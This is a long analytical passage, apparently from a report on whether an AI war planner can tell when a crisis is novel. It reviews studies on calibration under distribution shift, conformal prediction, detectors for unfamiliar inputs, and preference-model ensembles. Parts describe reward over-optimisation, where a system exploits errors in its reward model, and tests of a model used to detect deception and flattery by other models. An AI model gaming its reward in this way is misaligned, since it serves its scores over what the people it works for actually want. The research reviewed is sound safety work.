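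| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a request for help | Trials with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simpler method | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 0% |

In a kitchen experiment with a mobile robot and a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo chose acceptable plans 87% of the time but completed only 76% of tasks, because the robot sometimes failed to carry out a good plan. It asked for help in 67% of trials. As the theory predicts, the guarantee still held when Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, a worse model that was biased towards the last options on the list. The planning success rate was again 87%, but requests for help rose to 86% of trials.

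They also tried running the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counting how often it chose each option. This sometimes worked well, but in some scenarios none of the 20 runs chose the correct option, so agreement among them would have been a misleading reason for confidence.

KnowNo's fifth option would improve on the previous section's reserve for "none of these". Past crises in which the planner's list omitted the true aim would count as cases where "none of these" was correct, so they would help determine when that answer stays in the set. In the new crisis, the planner would still have to give "none of these" enough probability to keep it in the set.

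Ren and colleagues drew the test scenarios from the same distribution as the 400 calibration scenarios, so their experiments do not test novelty. They also assumed that the person knows the right answer and gives it faithfully. Leaders who are still making up their minds can't do that, and the options on the screen may influence what they choose.

In longer tasks, a robot's early actions affect what it faces later, so the steps of one task are not independent cases. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole task as a single case and score it by the step where the model had the least confidence in the correct action. By the same reasoning, a war with a hundred decisions would count as one case, so collecting 39 cases would require 39 past wars.

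Later work has mostly tried to extend the method or reduce how often the system asks for help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets, which reduces requests for help. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) translates instructions into temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order, and *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) adds a check on the translation's meaning. Fewer requests for help are an advantage in a kitchen, but a war planner trained the same way on routine crises might learn to return one aim in a novel crisis where it should return three.

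### Would a valid method flag every novel crisis?

A staff officer might reasonably object that the method is useless in a new crisis if it rules out none of the leader's possible aims. Officers already know the crisis is new and want to know which aim is more likely. If every decision brings another flag, they may start to ignore the flags.

If the record cannot narrow down the leaders' aims, a set containing all of them is still the correct warning. In the ask-or-act example, asking lost much less than acting on an overconfident 97% estimate, so a warning that makes the planner ask is useful even if it doesn't help identify the right aim.

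The reply seems right to that extent, and a flag need not stop the campaign. In the campaign to recover the province, a planner with all three aims in its set could go ahead with the steps common to all three and ask the leaders before the plans diverge. The leaders would then face fewer questions, each about a choice they have to make.

The objection also overestimates ordinary conformal prediction, which cannot detect on its own that a crisis is unfamiliar. If the model assigns probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1% to the three aims in a novel crisis, the planner with 39 past cases does not flag the crisis, and the officers see a single aim with a 90% guarantee that no longer applies. The planner would keep all three aims only if something else, such as a large likelihood ratio or low raw scores inside the network, had identified the crisis as unfamiliar.

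## Experiments on neural network confidence under distribution shift

If a planner's confidence fell whenever a crisis was unfamiliar, its conformal sets would tend to include more aims, and it would need no separate alarm for novel crises. Researchers have tested whether neural networks become less confident on unfamiliar data by training them on one kind of data and testing them on another. None of these networks modelled a political leader, but a planner would probably also use neural networks, and the experiments have thousands of cases with known answers, which the historical record lacks.

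### Correcting overconfidence with one number

Research from 2005 found that neural networks gave good probabilities on yes-or-no questions. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the larger and more accurate networks of the 2010s did not give good probabilities. On most of their image and document tasks, the expected calibration error was between 4% and 10%. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had a calibration error of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an old five-layer network.

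Neural networks seem to become overconfident partly because training rewards them for giving the right answer a high probability. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident. In one run, a network's error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities it assigned became less accurate. A planner that had learned to match every decision in a small archive could become overconfident in the same way.

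Guo, Pleiss and colleagues recommended a correction called temperature scaling. It divides all of a network's raw scores by the same number, $T$, before softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the raw score of answer $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. Designers choose the $T$ that best fits cases they held back from training. In the previous section's example, raw scores of 10, 6.1 and 5.4 gave the planner's three aims probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%. With $T = 2$, the probabilities become about 80%, 11% and 8%. The order of the answers never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

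This one number cut the 110-layer network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, raised the error to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 held-back images. A planner's designers would have only a few dozen past crises to work from, so they could perhaps estimate one number but certainly couldn't estimate many.

The method assumes that the held-back cases and the new ones come from the same distribution. If $T = 2$ suits familiar crises, the planner will also halve the differences between raw scores in a novel one. If those differences are as large as in a familiar crisis, its corrected confidence will be just as high.

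### Increasing the shift in steps

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well such corrections work as data become less familiar. They trained networks on clean photographs, then tested them on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity. They also trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements from 39 recorded features. To create a shift, they replaced some of the categories with random ones, roughly as happens when old codes disappear and new ones come into use.

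They compared an unmodified network with several alternatives, including temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten networks, and dropout, which averages many predictions from one network with random parts switched off for each prediction. The table shows how the calibration error varied across the shifted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had errors below the lower quartile, and a quarter above the upper.

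| Data | Calibration error | Unmodified | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 categories | Lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| Larger photographs, 1,000 categories | Lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
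| | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| Advertisement clicks | Lower quartile | 0.041 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |

On the small photographs, temperature scaling had a lower error than the ensemble at the lower quartile but eight times the ensemble's error at the upper quartile. A designer who compared the two methods only on familiar or slightly distorted images could easily have chosen the one that fails worse later. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, likewise calls calibration on familiar data a weak predictor of behaviour under shift.

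The advertising data are closer to what a planner might use, since a record of past crises would also consist largely of coded features. On these data, temperature scaling was worse than no correction at all, and the ensemble did no better than a single network by this measure. Later studies disagree about whether ensembles help with images. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites two studies in which ensembles were not necessarily better calibrated than their members.

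In these tests, the true answer was always one the network had been trained to give. Ovadia and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which networks were trained to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA and then tested on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct. A planner would face the same problem if its leaders wanted something missing from its list of aims.

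### Newer image models

By 2021, the 2017 result no longer held for all networks. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) notes that a 2021 study found that year's networks to be calibrated, and that findings depend partly on which designs and datasets researchers test.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that the newer models it tested were typically underconfident on familiar images. When the images changed, the newer models' calibration error fell, while that of older networks rose. Some of the newer models became slightly overconfident, but the ConvNeXt family remained underconfident even under severe shifts.

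Part of this improvement may come from two errors that cancel out. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on familiar images, with an average confidence of 80%. Under a shift, its accuracy drops to 78% and its confidence to 77%. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to one, even though the model's confidence barely fell. If a larger shift cut its accuracy to 60% and its confidence stayed near 77%, it would be badly overconfident.

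Even so, a planner built on an underconfident model would have a useful margin of safety, because with the losses in the ask-or-act example, asking too often was much less harmful than acting on a wrong aim. But designers might remove that margin by accident when they correct underconfidence in familiar crises. They would choose a $T$ below 1, which would also raise the planner's confidence in novel crises.

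Other studies of recent models are less encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models (large models trained on broad data) that analyse satellite images. Under heavy cloud, one had a calibration error of 0.400, meaning its confidence and accuracy differed by about 40 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images left the error at 0.403, and ensembles helped only partly. A Gaussian-process output layer, which becomes less certain as cases move further from the training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud with little change in accuracy.

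Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident seems to depend on how developers built and trained it. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) treats CLIP and SigLIP, two models that match pictures with text, as underconfident, and ordinary classifiers as somewhat overconfident under shift. It uses the classifiers' confidence to adjust that of CLIP and SigLIP, without needing the correct answers. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) changes how a network learns so that it keeps more of its early uncertainty, and reports lower calibration errors than most other methods at every level of image distortion. Such methods might improve a planner, but its designers would still have to test it on unfamiliar cases.

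### How far a case is from the training data

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, using shifts more natural than blurred photographs. The tasks included predicting the strength of concrete older than any in the training data and the output of a power plant on days hotter than those in its training record. Each method gave a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time.

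They tested each method on familiar cases, on a mild shift and on a severe one. Under the mild shift, the test cases overlapped with the training data but lay mostly towards one end of its range. Under the severe shift, the test cases in five datasets fell entirely outside the training range, and in the other two the relation between measurements and outcomes changed. The table gives average coverage over the seven datasets for some of the methods.

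| Method | Familiar cases | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst group of cases | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with conformal correction | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% |
| Dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% |
| Split conformal prediction with decision trees | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% |
| Boosted decision trees | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% |

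Four of these five methods had the same coverage on familiar cases, but their coverage ranged from 48% to 75% under the severe shift. No method was reliably best under that shift, and adjusting a method to do better on held-back familiar data had almost no relation to how it did under the shift (a correlation of 0.04).

Some failures have simple causes. In one dataset, decision trees learned to predict how much heating a building needs from designs with a glass area of at most 25% of the floor area. For designs with 40%, they gave the same predictions as at 25%, because a tree gives the same answer for everything beyond its last dividing line. They predicted about 22.8 units of heating when the true average was 25.4, and their ranges almost never contained the true value. By analogy, a tree-based planner trained on wars with up to 5,000 casualties would predict that leaders would accept the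 same terms at 50,000 as at 5,000.

Gaussian processes did better mainly by giving wider ranges. On one dataset of ship engines, a Gaussian process's ranges contained every true value but were twice as wide as the full spread of the data. Ranges that wide don't overstate certainty, but they are useless for choosing between outcomes, much like a planner that never rules out any of a leader's possible aims.

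Distance from the training data did not determine how badly the models failed. Typical prediction errors grew 1.4-fold for the power plant on hotter days but 70-fold for yachts at higher speeds, although both tests used cases beyond the training range. Coverage fell most where prediction errors grew most. A crisis can therefore differ greatly from past cases and still be easy to predict if leaders apply a familiar rule. A designer can measure how much the crisis differs from those cases, but cannot tell from them whether leaders still follow the rule.

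The weighted conformal method from the previous section behaved much as its theory suggests. It declined to answer in 98% of cases beyond the training range, which for a planner would mean ruling out none of a leader's possible aims. But for older concrete, it answered 3% of cases, about eight in each run, and its ranges contained the true strength in only 67% of those.

Lawal and colleagues' aircraft-engine data contain many readings from each engine. When they put different readings from the same engine in the training and calibration sets, the coverage of split conformal prediction on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, even without any shift. The calibration readings were too easy to predict because the model had been trained on other readings from those engines. A planner's designers could easily make the same mistake by training on some decisions from a war and calibrating on others from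 the same war.

### Three ways to read a language model's confidence

A planner would probably rely on a language model, because much of the evidence about leaders' aims is text. Such a model can express confidence in at least three ways:

- **Token probabilities.** A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the planner labels the three aims A, B and C, software can read off the probability of each letter.
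- **Stated confidence.** The user asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes a percentage.
- **Agreement.** The user asks the same question many times and counts how often the model gives the same answer.

None of these directly measures how likely the answer is to be right. The percentage is more text from the same model, and may follow how people usually write about confidence. Repeated answers can all share one mistake, as they sometimes did in the robot experiments of the previous section. Token probabilities depend on how developers trained the model, and *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that training on human preferences makes these probabilities less well calibrated.

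*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) compared agreement with token probabilities on mathematics problems, calibrating on some languages and testing on others. The agreement-based method had an average calibration error of 0.08, while token probabilities had 0.14. A version that combined the two did well on familiar data. But when the researchers moved it from one set of mathematics problems to another, it did worse than token probabilities alone, because the relation between agreement and token probability varied between datasets. This is a reason to distrust an AI war planner's formula for combining signals if its designers have fitted that formula only to familiar crises.

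*CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to give a confidence both before and after reasoning. The method improved calibration on graduate-level science and general-knowledge questions, although confidence on unfamiliar subjects still did not match accuracy. Confidence before reasoning could help a planner's staff judge early whether a question about the leaders is worth asking. A large rise in confidence during reasoning would also deserve a check, since the model would have gathered no new evidence about the leaders.

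The models in the *CALIBER* tests were much smaller than the best ones available in late 2026, so a planner built on a stronger model might do better. But the tests were easier than the planner's task in one respect. The science questions were unfamiliar to the model but already had answers, whereas leaders in a novel crisis may not have decided what they want.

### Good average calibration, poor calibration in each kind of case

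Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, is unusually close to what a planner needs. It answers predefined questions with probabilities instead of writing text, and its training rewards calibration. Guo, Deng and colleagues tested whether it could detect misbehaviour by other language models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. On 31 of their benchmarks, they asked it a generic yes-or-no question about whether the misbehaviour had occurred.

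Jev's calibration error was good when all 31 benchmarks were pooled, at 0.047, but the median error within single benchmarks was 0.168. Small benchmarks show some error by chance even when a model is perfectly calibrated, but chance would have produced a median of only about 0.074. In 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the error was larger than chance could plausibly explain.

Jev was good at telling misbehaviour from normal behaviour. On a typical benchmark, a random case of misbehaviour had about a 90% chance of scoring higher than a random normal case (a measure called AUROC, for which guessing would give 50%). But Jev's average probability of misbehaviour differed from the actual frequency by a median of 12.5 percentage points across benchmarks. The overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out in the pooled data.

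The same could happen with crises. Suppose a planner faces 100 border disputes and 100 hostage crises, and each time predicts with 70% confidence that leaders will accept a settlement. They accept in 90 of the border disputes and 50 of the hostage crises. The planner is right in 140 of 200 cases, or 70%, so its overall calibration error is zero, even though its confidence was 20 points too low for border disputes and 20 points too high for hostage crises.

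This problem differs from the one in the opening section, where novel crises were too rare to affect the average. Here each kind of crisis supplies half the cases, and the average is still misleading. Evaluators can correct for this by measuring calibration separately for each kind, as long as each has enough cases. But a novel crisis belongs to a kind with no past cases, so nobody knows how common each aim is among crises of that kind.

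Guo, Deng and colleagues tried to correct Jev's frequency estimates using only its own scores, but this made its decisions worse. Ten labelled cases from a benchmark usually helped them set a better threshold for calling something misbehaviour. This raised the median F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, from 0.71 to 0.79, but the score fell slightly on the benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels. A planner facing the first crisis of its kind would have no labelled cases.

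Jev's confidence was still useful for deciding which answers to check. When the researchers kept only the more confident half of its decisions, median accuracy rose from 79% to 93%. A planner could send its least certain conclusions to staff for checking, even if its confidence percentages were wrong. That would help in a novel crisis only if the planner was less certain about it than about other situations.

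### The evidence from forecasting tournaments

The best evidence that AI systems can judge probabilities in new situations comes from forecasting tournaments, which ask about events that have not happened yet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that, on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters on the site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. That gap is far too small to be statistically significant, and is down from about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 using a separate benchmark.

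These results make it hard to argue that language models can only repeat the past. They also suggest that a planner could forecast some of its leaders' decisions, such as whether the president will accept a ceasefire by a certain date, about as well as a good human forecaster.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that Metaculus questions are short-term, which limits the conclusions. The point is fair, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. This limit matters less for a planner, because many decisions in a crisis are only days or weeks away.

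A more serious difference is that forecast questions are resolved publicly, while leaders' aims often stay secret. If a forecasting site had asked in October 1962 whether Kennedy would agree to remove the missiles from Turkey in return for a Soviet withdrawal, it would have resolved the question as "no" from the public record, because his agreement was secret. A bot that put 95% on "no" would have scored well and learned from a wrong answer. Other questions about aims can never be resolved, such as what losses a president would have accepted in a war that ended early.

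The tournament also compares bots with people rather than measuring calibration. Because it averages over many questions, bots could tie with people over a whole season and still forecast poorly in its few unprecedented situations. The result depended on which bots were on the team, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by about 12 points per question. To choose the best models for a planner, designers would need a long list of resolved questions about their own leaders, and no such list seems to be publicly available.

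### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a model's confidence may not fall in novel crises, designers could add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. A simple one flags any case where the model's highest probability is below some limit. This needs no extra training, but it misses the cases where the model is confident and wrong. In experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, most networks trained to read handwritten digits gave confident answers when shown letters.

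Other detectors measure how far a case is from the training data, or use a second model trained to tell old cases from new ones. The free-energy measure in the previous section is also a detector. Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector ranks an unfamiliar case above a familiar one.

A staff officer can't tell from a high AUROC how often a flag will be right, because that also depends on how common novel crises are. Suppose five crises in 100 are novel, and a detector flags 90% of them along with 10% of routine crises. On average, it will raise 4.5 correct flags and 9.5 false alarms, so about two flags in three will be false.

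Such a detector would still be worth having under the assumptions of the ask-or-act example. In a routine crisis, a false alarm makes the planner ask, which loses 1 unit instead of the 0.6 lost by acting. Each false alarm thus adds 0.4 units of loss, for a total of 3.8. In a novel crisis, a correct flag replaces an expected loss of 4 with a loss of 1, so the 4.5 correct flags save 13.5 units. The benefit disappears if leaders tire of the questions and stop answering them carefully.

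The assumed 90% is the weak part of this calculation, because designers cannot test the detector on crises that have not happened. They could leave one kind of crisis, such as hostage-takings, out of the training data at a time and check whether the detector flags it. That would be harder than some standard tests. Ovadia and colleagues, for example, took networks that had learned to recognise animals and vehicles and tested them on photographs of house numbers. Few real crises will differ that much from the record, so most will be harder to flag.

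A detector can also react to differences unrelated to leaders' aims. It might rate a war with a new type of drone as very unfamiliar even if the leaders' aims have not changed.

### When familiar inputs hide changed aims

Most of the experiments so far concern new circumstances. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out that the best-known studies, including that of Ovadia and colleagues, change the inputs but not the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, the correct label for a photograph of a dog is still "dog" after the photograph is blurred. If leaders' aims change, however, the correct answer changes even when the circumstances stay the same.

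Lawal and colleagues include a real example of such a change. An inexpensive sensor device measured air quality on an Italian street, next to an accurate instrument. Using data up to the end of November 2004, models learned to convert the device's readings into carbon monoxide levels. In winter, at most 1.6% of the readings lay outside the training range on any one measurement, but the cold and the ageing of the sensors had changed how the readings related to carbon monoxide levels. In each month from December to March, the 95% ranges of a Gaussian process contained the true value only 69–74% of the time. They had contained it at least 93% of the time on held-back data from before December, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

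The weighted conformal method did respond to the shift. It gave no answer for 68% of the winter readings and covered 95% of the rest. Lawal and colleagues warn that such a good result is not guaranteed when the relation itself has changed.

Coverage averaged 81% in the two datasets where the relation changed and 46% in the five that went beyond the training range. But the changes in the relation were fairly mild, because the sensors still responded to the same gas, so these results don't show that changed aims are less dangerous than new circumstances. If a leader gives up on restoring a border and decides to remove the hostile government, the correct answer changes completely.

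Whether an outsider sees new circumstances or changed aims depends partly on what the planner records. The air-quality models did not receive the date as an input. If they had, a detector would have immediately flagged the winter readings as coming from a new period. Similarly, if a planner records only troop movements and diplomatic messages, a president's loss of faith in negotiations will look like an unexplained change of aims. If it also has notes of his private meetings, a detector may flag his new remarks as unfamiliar.

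But if we record enough details, every crisis will differ from every other, and a detector that uses them all will flag routine crises too. Leaders also sometimes change their minds without leaving any trace before the decision.

A planner could look for those changes by asking its leaders a few questions at the start of a crisis, including some whose answers it thinks it knows. Suppose it is 95% sure of each of five answers. If that confidence is justified and the answers are independent, it will get two or more wrong only about 2% of the time. If its true accuracy has fallen to 60%, it will do so about 66% of the time. The check would miss a change this serious about a third of the time, but it would work even when the crisis looked familiar.

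## Experiments on preference models and ensembles

Leaders have time to answer only a few of a planner's questions in a crisis. An ensemble of preference models might give the planner a warning without questioning them, since disagreement among the models suggests that the record leaves the matter open. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles helped with badly distorted photographs but not with advertising data. Other researchers have tested ensembles of the preference models that developers use to tune chatbots. These models learn from choices between two pieces of text rather than two ways to end a war, but a planner would probably use the same kind of model.

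### How an ensemble produces a range

A preference model usually starts as a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers replace its final layer with one that outputs a single score, then train it further on people's choices. They can build an ensemble from such models in three ways:

- **Separate models.** Each member is a full copy of the language model, with its own random final layer and its own further training. This takes the most computing.
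- **Separate final layers.** The members share one language model, called the base, and differ only in a small last part.
- **Adapters.** Each member adds its own small set of adjustable weights throughout the shared base.

The spread of the members' scores is their standard deviation:

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k - \bar{s})^2}$$

Here $s_k$ is the score from member $k$, $\bar{s}$ is the average score and $K$ is the number of members. The range for an outcome's score is the average plus or minus a multiple of the spread, and *RewardUQ* uses a multiple of 2 for ensembles of final layers. It calculates the highest probability that leaders prefer one outcome by comparing the top of that outcome's range with the bottom of the other's, and the lowest by comparing the bottom of that outcome's range with the top of the other's. A spread of 0.25 for each outcome would give the opening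 section's range of 50% to 88% for the probability that leaders prefer restoration to a settlement.

Without a precaution in training, the spread between members' scores can be meaningless, because a preference model learns only from differences between scores. One member could score restoration 2 and a settlement 1, while another scores them 12 and 11. Both give a 73% probability that leaders prefer restoration, yet the spread for each outcome is about 7. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Both members would then score the outcomes at about 0.5 and −0.5, which would remove the false disagreement.

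### Errors that every member shares

Suppose the five members of an ensemble put the probability that the leaders want restoration at 0.95, 0.96, 0.94, 0.97 and 0.93. The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is about 0.016, so a range of two standard deviations on either side runs from 0.92 to 0.98. But all five members share one base model and one record of crises, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. If the record contains only the public account of the Cuban missile crisis, for example, all five have wrongly learned that Kennedy gave up nothing in Turkey.

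How much the agreement is worth depends on how far the members' errors go together. Let $\sigma$ be the typical error of one member and $\rho$ the correlation between two members' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. Then

$$\text{typical error of the average} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}} \qquad\qquad \text{typical spread} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

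The five numbers can have the same spread of 1.6 percentage points whether their errors are independent or highly correlated. Their average is typically off by only 0.7 points if the errors are independent, about 3 points if the correlation is 0.8, and about 16 points, ten times the spread, if it is 0.99.

Adding members to an ensemble does little to reduce an error they share. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, going from five members to 100 would make the average only about 2% more accurate.

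### Does disagreement track error?

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested ensembles that judged summaries of Reddit posts. Each member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with its own random final layer, and was trained on a random half of the human choices. The members' averaged probabilities were well calibrated, even on summaries of news articles, which the models had not trained on.

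The spread was much less informative. To measure each error exactly, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability that people would prefer one summary to another, which individual human choices don't reveal. They therefore trained one model on all the human choices, treated its probabilities as the truth, and drew new choices from it to train the ensembles. The correlation between an ensemble's spread and its error rose slowly with size, from 0.25 for three members to 0.36 for 42. Even with 42 members, the spread explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

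A correlation of 0.36 gives staff some help in choosing which predictions to check. If disagreement and error roughly follow a bell curve, staff who checked the fifth of predictions with the most disagreement would catch about 37% of the worst fifth of errors, compared with 20% if they checked a random fifth.

Gleave and Irving also had people judge pairs of summaries on which the ensemble's members disagreed. After 4,096 judgments, the ensemble had learned no more than it would have from random pairs. The approach had helped in about three quarters of the simulated robot and video-game tasks in an earlier study. Gleave and Irving suspect that it failed here because the ensemble's members all came from one pretrained model and were too alike. A planner that used disagreement within an ensemble to choose its questions for leaders might also do no better than one that chose them at random.

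A planner's designers would almost have to start from a pretrained model, but they could start from several different pretrained models. A few dozen crises provide far too little data to teach a network to read orders and speeches.

### Searching for plans that the model overrates

Because a planner recommends the best-scoring of many plans, it tends to find plans whose scores are too high.

Suppose the leaders would value all the plans equally, and each score has a random error of about 1 point. If a staff compares three plans, the one with the highest score is overrated by about 0.8 points on average. If a planner compares 100 plans, the top one is overrated by about 2.5 points, and with 10,000 plans by about 3.9. For 100 plans, averaging the scores of five ensemble members with independent errors would reduce the overrating from 2.5 points to 1.1. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8,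 averaging would reduce it only to 2.3. The overrating is probably worse in practice, because a wide search also reaches plans unlike any in the record, where errors are likely to be larger.

As a system searches harder for high scores, the scores keep rising, but the true quality of what it finds rises at first and then falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied ensembles as a remedy. They used a large preference model in place of human judges, treated its scores as the truth, and trained smaller preference models on its choices. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the choices, because people often disagree about which answer is better. A chatbot then wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and an ensemble of five of the smaller models picked the one with the highest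 average score, the highest minimum score, or the highest average after a penalty for disagreement among the five.

When a quarter of the choices were reversed, ensembles improved the final answers by up to about 75% compared with a single preference model. Picking by average score still led to over-optimisation, but the other two rules avoided it.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent when Coste and colleagues trained the chatbot itself to get high scores. The two cautious rules reduced it, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behaviour. With a single preference model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large to eliminate over-optimisation, and it noticeably reduced quality. A planner could be given a similar penalty for departing from plans drawn up by human staffs, though old plans may be a poor fit for a novel crisis.

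When the chatbot trained on the average score and the choices contained errors, disagreement among the five members grew about 2.5-fold. At least some of the overrated answers therefore divided the ensemble, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use disagreement as a warning.

Ensembles that need less compute may give similar protection. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that three final layers on one base model did about as well as three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters did better than separate final layers.

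Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human choices. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random starting points and in which part of the same body of text they saw. They trained each one five times on the same choices, producing 25 preference models for every task and size. The models were almost equally accurate on familiar comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they picked different ones more than half the time.

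Differences in pretraining made the ensembles better. A larger preference model judged how often the summaries they picked beat those of the original system:

| What picked the summaries | Share that beat the original system |
|---|---|
| Single preference model | 85.3% |
| Five members with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Even in the most varied ensembles, the models shared some errors. In the human data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers contained lists, so people showed no preference for lists. But after training against an ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. When the preference models rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that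 all the models in an ensemble rewarded these habits, so no way of combining their scores would have prevented them.

They explain that an ensemble gives a reasonable picture of uncertainty near the cases where its members choose between close options, but underestimates it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Suppose past leaders slightly preferred campaigns with fewer ground troops. Every member might extend that preference indefinitely. All five would then give a high score to a plan to retake the province with no ground troops, and the planner would recommend it, although only ground troops could hold the province.

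The small models could probably imitate Coste and colleagues' large preference model more easily than people, because it was also a neural network. Leaders' aims are more like the human choices that Eisenstein and colleagues used, so that study's result is the better guide to what an ensemble would do for a planner.

### Newer preference models

More recent preference models still vary by chance. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten models on the same data with the same settings. The ten gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that variation may be harmless, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for one question doesn't change which answer it prefers. But a developer who trains only one model would see none of the variation.

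*RewardUQ* (2026) is the most thorough comparison of methods so far. It tests four ways to estimate the uncertainty in a score:

- 20 small final layers on one fixed base;
- eight adapters;
- dropout, with 20 predictions from one model;
- a single final layer whose uncertainty comes from a Bayesian formula.

The main experiments used about 62,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot answers rated by an AI system. The researchers then tested the models on RewardBench, which covers ordinary conversation, harder conversation, safety and reasoning. Most base models came from the Qwen 3 family and had 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

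The experiments tested calibration most closely on the models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. All four methods had a calibration error below 0.1. Their ranges were also accurate, missing the true frequency by less than one percentage point on average.

No method scored best in every setting, using a score that rewards confident correct answers and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian layer came first in most settings but did worse than the 20 final layers after training on UltraFeedback. The base mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the base fixed improved a great deal when it had already trained on millions of other preference comparisons. This is discouraging for a planner because nobody has millions of comparisons made by presidents, although a base trained on ordinary people's preferences might still help.

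Larger models were more overconfident. They made more correct predictions, but their confident errors fell too slowly for the ranking score to keep improving at the same rate. Small models mostly gave probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident in the few cases where they were sure. Gleave and Irving had found that calibration improved with size, but their largest model had only about 1.3 billion parameters, and they measured average calibration rather than confident errors. A planner's designers would probably choose a large model for its accuracy, so they would especially need to watch for confident errors.

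A calibration error just below 0.1 would be too high for some of a planner's decisions. If claims at 97% confidence are right only 87% of the time, the expected loss in the ask-or-act example is $20 \times 0.13 = 2.6$ for acting on them, compared with 1 for asking.

The shift from UltraFeedback to RewardBench is mild. Both consist of pairs of chatbot answers, and what makes an answer good is probably much the same in both. A planner's equivalent might be learning from one decade's border disputes and predicting the next decade's. Predicting aims in a novel crisis would be more like training a model on chatbot answers and then using it to predict which peace terms people would accept. *RewardUQ* also tests the models only on fixed pairs of answers, without any system searching for answers that they overrate.

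### Penalising uncertain plans

The three rules that Coste and colleagues tried for picking answers are closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula. In plain notation, the cautious score of a plan is

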